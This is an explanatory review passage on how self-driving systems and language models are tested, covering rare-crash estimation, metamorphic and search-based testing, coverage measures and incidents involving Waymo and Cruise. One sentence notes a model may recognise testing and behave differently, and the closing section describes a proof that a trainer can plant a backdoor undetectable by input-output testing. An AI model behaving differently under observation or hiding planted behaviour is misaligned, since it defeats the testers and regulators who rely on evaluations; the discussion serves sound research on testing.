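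The main evidence Liu and colleagues offer for their model is that simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The types and locations of the crashes also resemble those in Ann Arbor. But the team had adjusted the model until its crashes matched the records. After each run of the simulation, they compared the two and multiplied the probability of each kind of human error by a factor of between 0.5 and 2. The close agreement therefore mostly shows that the adjustment worked. There is also no particular reason to expect a small site full of junctions to have the same crash rate as Michigan as a whole.

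Matching the crash rate would not be enough anyway, because that rate depends both on how often drivers make dangerous mistakes and on how often other drivers avoid them. With invented numbers, there would be three crashes per million miles if drivers made 300 mistakes and 1% caused a crash, or if they made 30 and 10% did. A self-driving car that avoided a crash after only half of these mistakes would crash 150 times per million miles in the first case and 15 times in the second. Crash records can't be used to tell these cases apart, but records of near misses could help.

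The model of ordinary driving has been checked less than the crashes have. The 2025 version reports the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights, but the team had no real data to compare them with. In 2021 Feng and colleagues tested the same kind of distance-keeping formula on highways, including a version fitted to driving data from Virginia. They found that it produced unnatural speeds and gaps between cars, and concluded that testers could not use existing models of this kind directly. Instead, they built their own traffic from recorded manoeuvres, and its speeds and gaps were very close to the real ones. Part I cites this data-based approach and the 2025 version describes the formulas, yet both report the same Autoware crash rate from the same number of laps and hours.

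The Autoware figures also include collisions at speed differences of less than 5 mph, many of which human drivers would never report, so the comparison with human drivers probably makes Autoware look worse than it is. But even if human drivers had ten times as many crashes as the records show, Autoware's rate would still be about 100 times theirs.

Better models of how crashes develop might reduce the number of tests needed. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous traffic for unrealistic behaviour and movement, and for the wrong mix of situations. Its simulator, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide the vehicles through four stages, in which a driver forms an intention, notices the risk, reacts and collides. However, researchers have few detailed records of real crashes and would need to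 keep some of them back to check the simulator.

### When a few crashes carry most of the weight

Even with a perfect traffic model, an unbiased test can give a wrong answer nearly every time. In the ideal example, the car crashed in 3 runs per million and the test made every crash 10,000 times more likely. If the car also has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, and this causes another 3 crashes per million runs, the test leaves those crashes as rare as in ordinary traffic, so each has a weight of 1.

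A test of 3,200 runs has about a 99% chance of producing no crash of the second kind. The tester then reports a rate of about 3 per million, half the true figure, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the other 1% of tests, one of these crashes happens and the estimate jumps to more than 300 per million. The average over many tests is the correct 6 per million, but hardly any single test gives an estimate close to that.

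Weights can also grow during a run. With ε at 0.5, the weight roughly doubles each time the selected vehicle could have done something dangerous but didn't. If the car gets through ten such moments and then crashes for an unrelated reason, that crash counts as about 1,000 crashes. This couldn't happen often in the 400-metre highway tests, because the program interfered only about six times per mile.

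Feng and colleagues show that the problem can get exponentially worse as a test alters more vehicles over more time, so they alter only one vehicle at a time, and only at selected moments. They justify this with American figures from 2018, when about 91.5% of road deaths occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. The method can still produce several mistakes in a row. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a vehicle cut in and Autoware braked to a stop, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it.

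Testers can calculate an effective sample size, which falls when a few runs account for most of the total weight. But they can calculate it only from the runs they have done, so in the example with two kinds of crash, it would give no warning in 99% of tests.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how large such errors can be when using importance sampling to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs. They chose outputs whose true probabilities they could work out separately, some as low as one in a billion. A few repetitions can easily miss the worst errors, so they measured the range of error that covered 95% of repeated runs. For outputs rarer than one in 10 million from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that range extended on average to a factor of about 16 from the true value. This is impressive for estimates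 that each used only 128 samples after training, but an error that large could easily determine whether a regulator judges a car safer or more dangerous than a human driver. The method also changes the model's internal parameters, so a tester without access to them could not use it.

### Reaching a crash in stages

The main alternative, subset simulation, avoids weights by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and anything else. The first stage might cover runs in which the gap fell below 5 metres, the next those in which it fell below 3 metres, and so on down to a collision. If F₁ to F₅ are the five stages before a crash, then

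P(crash) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₅ | F₄) × P(crash | F₅)

If each of five stages has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, and the last stage has a 30% chance of leading to a crash, the probability of a crash is 3 in a million. None of the individual probabilities is hard to estimate.

The tester starts with ordinary simulated traffic and keeps the runs that reach the first stage. The program makes small random changes to those runs, for example by having another vehicle brake slightly earlier. It accepts or rejects each change so that the runs still reach that stage but otherwise stay as typical of ordinary traffic as possible. The tester counts how many now reach the next stage, and repeats the process. If all the runs were independent, fewer than 30,000 would give a 10% error, compared with 33 million for plain simulation. In practice the method needs more runs, because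 each new run resembles the one it came from. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) notes that the method's accuracy depends heavily on how well the program generates these variations.

Engineers first used subset simulation under that name to calculate how likely structures are to fail, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called importance splitting. Subset simulation suits black boxes because the tester needs only the system's inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, 2011).

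The method's weak point is that the score may not reflect the danger. For example, a car that never notices motorcycles may pass hundreds of them at a comfortable distance and get a safe score each time. If a car can fail in several unrelated ways, the early stages may also lead the program towards one of them and away from the others. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to deal with such systems. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in another method that searches by making small changes guided by a score. In their comparison on language models, it never produced the outputs with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

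At least one car maker already uses similar techniques. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing self-driving software to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. One of the papers, by Ji and colleagues, applied subset simulation to traffic patterns learned from real recordings of cars following each other. This method estimates how often failures would occur, whereas some searches only look for failures. The practitioners said they were using similar methods, but that the number of things that can vary in a scenario was a major obstacle. Even simple scenarios have many variables, and the practitioners found it unclear which ones the researchers had included. They also doubted whether simulated scenarios were realistic enough. When five people at the company rated 12 open questions about testing, how to show that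 a simulation is credible scored 4.2 out of 5, behind only two questions about software that uses a single network for everything from sensors to steering.

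## How probes look for hidden weaknesses

A tester who is looking for a weakness rather than estimating a crash rate can choose the inputs that seem most likely to expose it, however rare they are in real traffic. In one recent search of this kind, 520 of 20,635 simulated drives, or about 2.5%, went wrong. A program kept choosing situations similar to those that had already caused trouble, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in real traffic.

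ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are unsafe. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that engineers have to look for unknown unsafe scenarios as well as test the known ones. A successful probe turns an unknown unsafe scenario into a known one by revealing conditions in which the system performs badly.

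### Tests that need no answer key

Testers often don't know what the right output is. Nobody can say exactly how fast a car should be going at each moment on a particular street, for example. Metamorphic testing works without that knowledge. The tester changes an input x to x′ and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs f(x) and f(x′), whatever the correct values are. If a program squares numbers, changing the sign of x should leave the output the same.

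T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998. DeepTest later applied it to driving images. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that CheckList, a 2020 set of tests for language software, included checks of this kind.

Some changes to a system's input should leave its output the same, while others should alter it in a known direction. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses both kinds of change to test driving systems. If night falls, the car should slow down. If the car is already steering around an obstacle, adding other road users should not change its steering.

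In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into such relations. One is that a car approaching a junction should slow down if a red light appears. To test it, their program takes a recording of a car approaching a junction, paints a red light into the picture, and generates a new video clip from the result. A driving model then predicts a speed for both the original and the new clip. If the speed for the new clip isn't clearly lower, the model has violated the relation.

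One study tested six small driving models on altered versions of 384 recordings. Between 9% and 28% of the altered clips produced a violation, depending on the model and the country. With nine relations that experts had written by hand, the range was 5% to 16%.

Finding more violations is an improvement only if they are real. Fifteen licensed drivers judged a sample of 118 pairs of clips and considered the model's driving reasonable in about a third of the cases the test had reported as violations. They also objected to some driving that had passed. In one clip with an added red light, the model slowed down but did not stop, which satisfied the relation even though drivers must stop at a red light.

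*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a language example in which a model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. One premise is that all social media applications have chat or video features. The testers reword it to say that every application either isn't a social media application or has chat or video features. The two versions are logically equivalent, so the model's answer should stay the same. The model answered "Unknown" to the first version and "No" to the second, so the testers could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which.

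Zhou and colleagues ran 3,091 such pairs on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The models gave inconsistent answers to between 21% and 29% of the pairs. When the team also marked the answers against a key, GPT-5.2 was right on 73% of the original questions but right both times on only 57% of the pairs. In the 16% of pairs that make up the difference, it was right only on the original question, which an ordinary test would have counted as correct.

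Rewording an input can accidentally change its meaning. If "my car has four wheels" becomes "my vehicle has four wheels", it no longer follows that the speaker owns a car. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, using 36 relations such as replacing words with synonyms or adding typing errors. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests, but the researchers checked 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults.

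Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this by changing the logical formula first and then translating it into English. They found five false reports among 360, but people checked only the 54 that another language model had flagged as suspicious, so there may have been more.

### Errors that stay consistent

A model passes a consistency test if it makes the same mistake both times. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original question was wrong.

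In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) worked out which mistakes this kind of test can't detect, using models that read values from charts. Suppose a bar stands for 20 and the model always reads 3 too high, so it answers 23. If the tester redraws the chart in different colours, the model answers 23 again and passes. If the tester doubles the data instead, the answer should double to 46. But the bar now stands for 40, so the model answers 43, and the mismatch exposes the error.

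Doubling the data would not expose a model that reads every value 10% too high, because its output would also double, from 22 to 44. Adding 10 to every value would expose it, because the output should rise from 22 to 32 but would rise to 33.

In general, let e be the model's error, so that it reports e(a) when the true value is a, and let φ be the change that the edit should make to the answer. The error is invisible when

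e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

For an edit that should change nothing, φ(a) = a, so the equation holds for every consistent error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that multiplying and adding are together enough to expose every error of the form e(a) = αa + β. The proof assumes exact comparison, but their experiments allow a 5% difference, which would hide the gap between 32 and 33.

They classified 200 wrong answers by hand, and 151 had this form. The other 49 were mixed-up labels. A model that always confuses A with B will still look consistent if the tester swaps A and B. Shifting every label by one place works better. On 150 charts with six labels, it exposed 66 errors, while swapping exposed 8. Khanbayov and Kurban say this eightfold gain matches their theory, but the theory's factor of eight refers to how many kinds of error each edit misses, so the match looks like a coincidence.

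### Searching for a crash

An automated search runs many test cases and uses the results to choose the next ones. It scores each run by how close it came to failure, as subset simulation does, but unlike subset simulation it does not estimate how likely the failure is. Suppose the smallest gap between the cars is 12 metres in one run of a cut-in test and 3 metres in another. The search keeps the second run and tries several copies of it with slightly different starting distances and speeds. It then keeps the copies with the smallest gaps and repeats the process until the cars collide or time runs out.

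The score depends on the skill. For lane keeping, *PerturbationDrive* (2026) uses the car's average and greatest distance from the centre of the lane, and how soon it failed. It runs up to 7,500 simulations by default. Instead of random changes, Hodge and colleagues use one language model to propose scenarios and a second to criticise them. After each simulation, the program either tries something similar or looks for a new kind of difficulty.

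The search that found 520 failures is from *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026). They tested the part of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, that plans the car's movements. Their program started from 712 scenarios with one other vehicle and varied that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvres. The score combined two averages over each whole run: the distance between the vehicles, and how far the car strayed from the centre and direction of its lane. A brief near miss in an otherwise calm drive would therefore hardly affect the score.

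A run counted as a failure if the car collided, stayed still for too long or failed to complete its task. At least 407 of the 520 failures were not collisions. In many of them the car got stuck, or failed to make an emergency stop or pull over when told to. The team traced all 520 to 15 underlying faults.

The team also compared the full method with simpler ones, running each for nine hours. Random testing found 4 distinct faults, and the full method found 10. Removing either the scoring system or the method of constructing scenarios reduced the total to 7. The team had read Apollo's code to find out which kinds of driving situation it distinguishes, and built the scenarios from those, so this wasn't a pure black-box test. An outside tester without access to the code would have to guess those situations.

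### Turning rules into situations

A tester can also start from a written rule and construct situations in which it applies. The rule must state when it applies and what the car must then do. For example, if the car is behind a bicycle and later ahead of it, the car must have kept a safe distance throughout the overtaking. The tester has to create the conditions for the rule before checking whether the car follows it.

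*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) automates this for rules based on Virginia's driving laws. Its program works out the different ways a rule's conditions can arise. One rule concerns following a moving vehicle too closely, which means being behind it, in the same lane and too near. The test has to begin with at least one of these three conditions unmet, which gives seven possible combinations, but only four are physically possible. For each of those four, the program places the vehicles, plans routes that should bring about all three conditions, and adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to keep them near the car under test.

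With about 80 simulations for each of two driving programs, the method produced 12 of 15 possible situations. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced 5. Saha and colleagues count the situations reached but do not count rule violations, so their results show that the method can set up a test but not how well the programs drove. *AutoMT*, which also starts from traffic rules, does report violations.

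Neither program ever overtook another vehicle by using the opposite lane, even when the planned route required it. They had not learned this manoeuvre, so they never broke the rule about it. In formal logic, a car that never overtakes satisfies the rule "if the car overtakes, it must do so safely". A report that lists only violations would make such a car look competent at overtaking, so the tester also needs to report how often each rule's conditions arose.

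### When a search finds nothing

How much a clean result is worth depends on the chance that the search would have found the weakness if it existed. Call this chance d, and let π be the probability the tester gave to the weakness beforehand. If the search reports no false failures, the probability that the weakness exists after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular weakness, and a search fails to find it. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the weakness if it existed, the tester's estimate should fall to 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to 47%, even if the search ran many thousands of simulations.

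Testers rarely know d. They can estimate it by running the search on software with known faults and counting how many it finds, although the estimate may not hold for other kinds of fault. The Apollo experiment gives some idea of how low d can be. Random testing missed at least 6 of the 10 faults that the better search found in the same time. It found nothing new after the third hour, so a tester could easily have concluded that few faults were left. The better search was still finding new faults in the seventh hour, but it found only 10 of the 15 that the team found with its full set of tests.

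A search can also miss a weakness because its changes are too mild. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked language models whether a rewritten program still behaved like the original. A model might do well because it had seen the examples in training, so the researchers altered the code, for instance by adding comments or unused variables. GPT-5.4 performed about as well on the altered code. The researchers conclude that it is stable under those changes. They do not conclude that it had never seen the examples, because it might still recognise a memorised program after small edits. Finding no weakness is also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

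### What a failure is worth

A search that rewards small gaps can easily find crashes that nobody could avoid, such as one where a much slower vehicle cuts in so close that the car behind has no time to react and brake. In the Michigan tests, Liu and colleagues left out cases they judged infeasible. A tester who includes such cases will find many crashes but learn little about whether the car drives worse than a competent person.

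One of the Apollo faults was clearly avoidable. The car detected a stationary vehicle about 20 metres ahead and could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but it hit the vehicle because the software that smooths the ride prevented it from braking fully. Twenty other failures were collisions with vehicles that cut in. A reader would need to know the gaps and closing speeds to judge whether those were avoidable.

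The situation also has to be realistic enough for the failure to matter. The drivers who judged the altered clips in *AutoMT* rated about 65% of them as realistic. In one clip, the program had added pedestrians but also removed some trees, so if a driving model reacted differently, the missing trees could have been the reason. Liang and colleagues defend another clip, with a pedestrian in an unlikely place, as a rare but possible event. That is fair, because a probe doesn't have to represent ordinary traffic, but a regulator would still want to know roughly how rare the event is before deciding how much it matters.

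Raw counts of failures can also mislead, because a search tends to find the same fault repeatedly. The 520 Apollo failures came from 15 faults, and one fault caused 88 of the failures. *Dynasto* (2026) compares search methods by the number of valid, distinct failures each finds, which is a better measure.

Engineers usually need to find the cause before they can repair the whole class of failures. In one Apollo failure, the car could not reach its destination lane because the software did not plan lane changes between lanes whose centres were more than 3.8 metres apart, and these were 3.88 metres apart. Anyone who knows the threshold can predict which other roads will cause the same problem and check that a repair works on all of them. Kim and colleagues patched 4 of the 15 faults, and those failures disappeared without obvious side effects. They considered many of the others riskier to repair,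 because changing how the software optimises its path could spoil driving that already worked.

A learned system may have no such line of code to correct. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. Developers can filter the outputs, change the instructions or train the model on the failed cases. But a model that now passes those cases may have learned only how to handle them. To find out whether the repair worked more generally, testers need new cases of the same kind that the developers have not seen. They should also repeat the old tests to check that nothing else has become worse.

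### Guessing what the system relies on

If a tester changes one thing about an input and the output changes, the system must be responding to that change. Zhou and colleagues used this to study how language models reason. They replaced the meaningful words in a problem with letters, so that "social media application" became "object with property P", and kept the logic the same. The models gave inconsistent answers in 33% of these tests, compared with 16% when the team only changed the arrangement of the premises, such as by reordering or repeating them.

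This suggests that the models rely partly on what the words mean, not just on the logical structure. But sentences about "property P" are also unusual and awkward to read, which alone could cause mistakes. Testers could check by replacing the original words with other familiar words instead of letters. If the answers then stayed the same, unfamiliar wording would be the likelier explanation. Probes are good at ruling out explanations, provided that the tester has thought of them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) investigates whether explanation software can suggest what to change.

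Records of past tests can also suggest alternatives, but they are weaker evidence because many things differ from one test to the next. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,122 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system, half of which had ended with the car leaving its lane. The programs they trained to predict the outcome did best when given both the shape of the road and the car's speed, steering and other behaviour. However, the car's behaviour is known only after it has driven, so programs that rely on it can't predict the outcome of a test that nobody has run.

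A feature that predicts failure may have nothing to do with how the software makes decisions. Sharp bends could predict failure because the software misjudges them, or because any car is harder to keep in its lane on a sharp bend. To find out which, a tester could run a different driving program on the same bends at the same speeds.

Even well-controlled probes leave several possible mechanisms for a behaviour. Suppose a self-driving car slows down every time a tester adds a red traffic light but never when they add a green one. The car might be detecting traffic lights, or it might respond to any bright red disc above the road. The tester can check by showing it a round red shop sign. If the car ignores the sign, it might still be relying on the position of the lit lamp, the black casing around it or some combination that nobody has considered. Each possibility needs another test, whereas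 a mechanistic explanation would show which of these features matter without testing each one separately.

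## What a test suite leaves uncovered

The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Suppose a tester describes a cut-in with ten parameters: the gap, the closing speed, how sharply the other car moves over, its size, the curve of the road, the lane width, the light, the rain, the grip of the surface and the distance to the car behind. If each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each test took ten minutes, a track crew working day and night would need about 186 years to run them all. A simulator could run them much faster, but with 20 parameters there would be about 95 trillion combinations.

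### Covering every pair

In pairwise testing, the tester chooses cases so that every pair of values from different parameters, such as heavy rain and an 8-metre gap, occurs together at least once, without running every full combination. Ten parameters with five values each give 1,125 such pairs. Each case covers 45 of them, and a few dozen cases can cover them all.

NIST, the American standards institute, gives an example small enough to check by eye. A program has four on-off settings, which makes 16 combinations, but five of them are enough to include every pair. With driving conditions in place of the settings, the five tests are:

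| Test | Rain | Darkness | Cyclist | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But none of the five tests has darkness with neither a cyclist nor a van, so a car that drives too fast on empty roads at night could pass them all.

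*Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest test suites known at the time for ten parameters with five values each.

| What the suite covers | Test cases | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 36 | 0.0004% |
| Every set of three | 185 | 0.002% |
| Every set of four | 1,245 | 0.01% |
| Every set of six | 44,368 | 0.5% |
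| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 | 100% |

Any three parameters can be set in 125 ways, and a pairwise suite of 36 cases can include at most 36 of them. If a fault depends on three parameters having particular values, and the tester doesn't know which values, the suite has at most a 29% chance of triggering it. If the fault depends on four, the chance is below 6%.

Testers accept leaving larger combinations of parameters untested because most software faults seem to involve only a few. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most failures, and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. In one NASA database program, pairs of values were enough to trigger 93% of the failures, and sets of three were enough to trigger 98%. NIST therefore calls testing all four- to six-way combinations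 "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

That finding is plausible for programs made of explicit rules, because programmers seldom write a rule with seven conditions. Its application to neural networks is much less clear, because every output can depend on thousands of inputs at once.

### Harmless changes that fail together

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) checked how much small test suites miss in models that answer questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions and altered each picture in 20 ways, using five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths. They also altered the wording in 20 ways, for example by adding typing errors. Running all 400 combinations of a picture change and a wording change showed every failure that a smaller suite would have missed.

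In one example, the model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when some letters in the question were replaced by similar-looking characters. With both changes together, it answered "Brown". It passed all 40 single changes and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, but failed four of the 400 combinations.

For the two Qwen models in the study, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed with each change applied alone failed under at least one combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. Of the questions that also passed all 25 maximum-strength tests, 11% to 14% still failed at least one other test. One reason may be that the stronger edits often changed different letters from the weaker edits, so a maximum-strength test did not include them. Pairwise suites of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable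 questions.

When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance explains few of the failures. The models they tested are small by current standards, and larger ones may be steadier. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that deep-learning researchers have mostly used combinatorial methods to produce varied inputs, and that predicting how a model will respond to many changes at once is still difficult.

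### Why similar inputs can get different answers

Driving software has to turn a continuous range of situations into a choice, such as going or giving way. The choice flips somewhere in that range, and in a learned system nobody has written down where. Two situations on either side of that point can be almost identical but have very different outcomes.

Networks also add up many small quantities. A simple detector might multiply each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If every pixel instead changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 10. The two altered pictures are equally close to the original. A tester who tried only random changes would wrongly conclude that the detector was stable.

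Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a system can pass many tests near a point and still fail the next one. The Michigan test's assumption that a pass is evidence about similar cases is more reasonable for gaps and speeds than for camera images.

### What a coverage percentage counts

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a suite exercises, and it depends heavily on what the tester counts. In the ten-parameter example, five tests can include every value of every parameter if the first test uses the first value of each parameter, the second test uses the second value, and so on. The same five tests cover 20% of the pairs of values, 4% of the triples and 0.00005% of the full combinations.

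| Measure | What 100% means | What the suite can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter ranges | Each value of each parameter appears | Values that are dangerous only together |
| Combinations | Each pair (or set of three, and so on) appears | Faults that need more values than that |
| Scenario categories | Each listed type of situation appears | Types that nobody listed |
| Recorded crash types | Each type of crash in the records has a test | Variants of a type, and crashes that people don't have |
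| Operational design domain | Each listed road, weather and traffic condition appears | Differences that the list ignores |

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that developers usually argue for coverage one factor at a time, or for two or three factors together. They propose drawing each traffic scene as a graph, with lines connecting vehicles that follow, pass or face each other. A program can then look for typical patterns, such as one car following another while a third drives alongside, and calculate how many of the vehicles fit a pattern. This works for any number of vehicles, but people still have to choose the patterns. Mühlenstädt and Bause also train a neural network to group similar scenes without a list of patterns, which could help testers find unusual scenes.

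At the Dutch research organisation TNO, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, showed how much the choice of measure matters. They used drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. They also labelled them with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "braking". Their first measure asks whether each tag appears at least n times in each category:

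coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here N is the number of scenarios in a category that have a given tag, and the sum is over every pair of tag and category. With n = 10, coverage was 100%.

Their second measure, the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario, was only about 75% for the same data. In the remaining time, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for a car with nothing ahead of it would raise the score to 100%. That category would be accurate, but it would put very different kinds of driving under one label. The measure helps find stretches of data that the list doesn't cover. It can't reveal situations missing from the data, and motorway recordings contain few pedestrians.

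The crash types in the Michigan test account for 63.3% of local crashes, which Liu and colleagues call reasonable coverage, though they accept that the list may not represent all city driving. But a test for a type of crash covers only some of the ways it can happen. Autoware passed with pedestrians at marked crossings and failed with pedestrians elsewhere, and both tests belong to the same crash type. If the team had tested only marked crossings, the figure would still have been 63.3%, and Autoware would have passed its only pedestrian test. A pedestrian crash could also involve a child running out from behind a van or someone falling off a kerb, and each would need its own test.

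The percentage is also based on crashes involving human drivers. A self-driving car may rarely have the crashes that people have most often, and may have others that hardly appear in the records.

A more detailed list of conflict types helps with the variants. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types from a large American study of everyday driving, including 17 kinds of rear-end conflict. It trains a small program to recognise which types appear in a recording, so people don't have to watch every clip. The program was trained on labels from a larger AI model, which had itself been trained on a small set of human labels, so it may repeat the larger model's mistakes. The program also uses the car's internal processing of its sensor data, so an outside tester could not run it without the manufacturer's help.

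### Do generated cases add anything?

A program can generate a thousand nearly identical cut-ins. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a set of cases by how much they differ. It compares the positions, speeds and accelerations of all the vehicles over time, calculates a distance between each pair of cases, and combines the distances into one number. Testers can use this number to compare programs that generate cases. A high score doesn't mean that the cases are hard or relevant, because moving a distant car around would raise it without affecting the car under test.

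Newer simulators use generative AI to produce traffic from a written request, and may not produce what the tester asked for. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that results in a daytime scene with only vehicles. The paper measures coverage in three ways: the conditions the tester requested, those that appeared, and those supported by runs that are neither duplicates nor simulator errors. In the main experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced everything the tester asked for, and the other 56 produced only part of it. On a second set of routes, 74 of 80 produced everything requested. Counting requests would have overstated the coverage in both cases.

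Cui and colleagues would let a tester stop when new runs add little coverage, reveal few new kinds of failure and barely change the estimated failure rate. This rule is a sensible way to manage a testing budget, but meeting it is weak evidence that few faults remain, because a poor search can stop finding new faults early, as random testing did with Apollo.

Researchers have done much more work on generating dangerous test cases than on deciding when there are enough. Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues selected for their review with a car maker, 16 were about generating such cases and one was about the completeness of testing.

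### When conditions change

A suite that covers its domain well on the day of the test may cover it less well a year later, because roads, vehicles, people's habits and the way a company uses its software all change. This has happened in medicine, where British researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's mammography software for newer images.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that some cars blocked junctions while waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller.

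A single car would probably have passed a test with one dead traffic light. The problem depended on how many cars requested help at the same time, which is not a feature of any one car's surroundings. Scenario lists rarely include conditions like this.

### After the first impact

Most tests are short, but accidents can develop in several stages. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

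Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact to the side of the car. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually sensible. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

A test suite could include a pedestrian in the road, a crash caused by another driver and a move to the kerb after a minor bump, and the car could pass all three tests. The danger came from the sequence of events, combined with the car's incorrect classification of what had just happened. If ten things can happen at each of four stages, there are 10,000 possible sequences, and a tester can't cover them by testing each stage separately.

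Many tests also end too early. The Michigan scenarios stop at the first collision, and Liu and colleagues restart the simulated laps after every crash. These tests would have recorded the Cruise car's first impact as a failure, but could not have shown that the car would drive on afterwards. A company that fixed only the reported fault might have improved the braking without stopping the car from driving on after a collision.

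### What the simulator leaves out

Liu and colleagues say their simulation differs from real roads mainly in its sensor data and in how people behave. Because Autoware received true positions, the results cannot show how often it would miss a pedestrian in poor light or a cyclist behind a van.

This probably makes the pedestrian results too favourable. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres in half a second, so even a short delay in detecting a pedestrian can leave the car too little distance to stop.

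The equipment at the Michigan track can insert virtual vehicles into a real car's camera images, which would test the detection software as well. But the images would be artificial, and a network might perform better or worse on them than on real ones. Testers could check this by recording real situations, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the car's responses to both.

Simulated people are hard to check because real pedestrians respond to the car's movements. They may hesitate, step back, or wave the car on. A simulator that leaves this out could make a car look more dangerous than it is, because some pedestrians would get out of the way, or safer than it is, because others would do something unexpected.

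### Harm that nobody is marking

A test can put a car in the right situation and still miss a harm that the pass criterion doesn't cover. For example, a stationary car may delay an ambulance without hitting anyone. Liu and colleagues fail a car only for collisions and explicitly leave congestion out of their study, although they cite reports that Cruise cars had blocked junctions in San Francisco and caused severe disruption.

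Autoware stays at least 5.5 seconds behind the car in front, which did not affect its pass either. If every car did that, a lane could carry at most about 650 cars an hour, compared with about 1,600 at 2.2 seconds, the longest normal gap. Thousands of cars driving this way could slow traffic across a city, even though a single one is only a nuisance.

Testers can easily add a limit on how long a car may stand still without a reason, as the Apollo study did. It is harder to foresee the harm and decide how to weigh it against others. A strict limit on stopping might encourage developers to make cars that pull out when they should wait.

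### Behaviour designed to escape testing

Someone could also hide a behaviour from testers on purpose. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the person who trains a model can plant a behaviour that no practical amount of testing its inputs and outputs will find. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which protect much of the internet, are secure.

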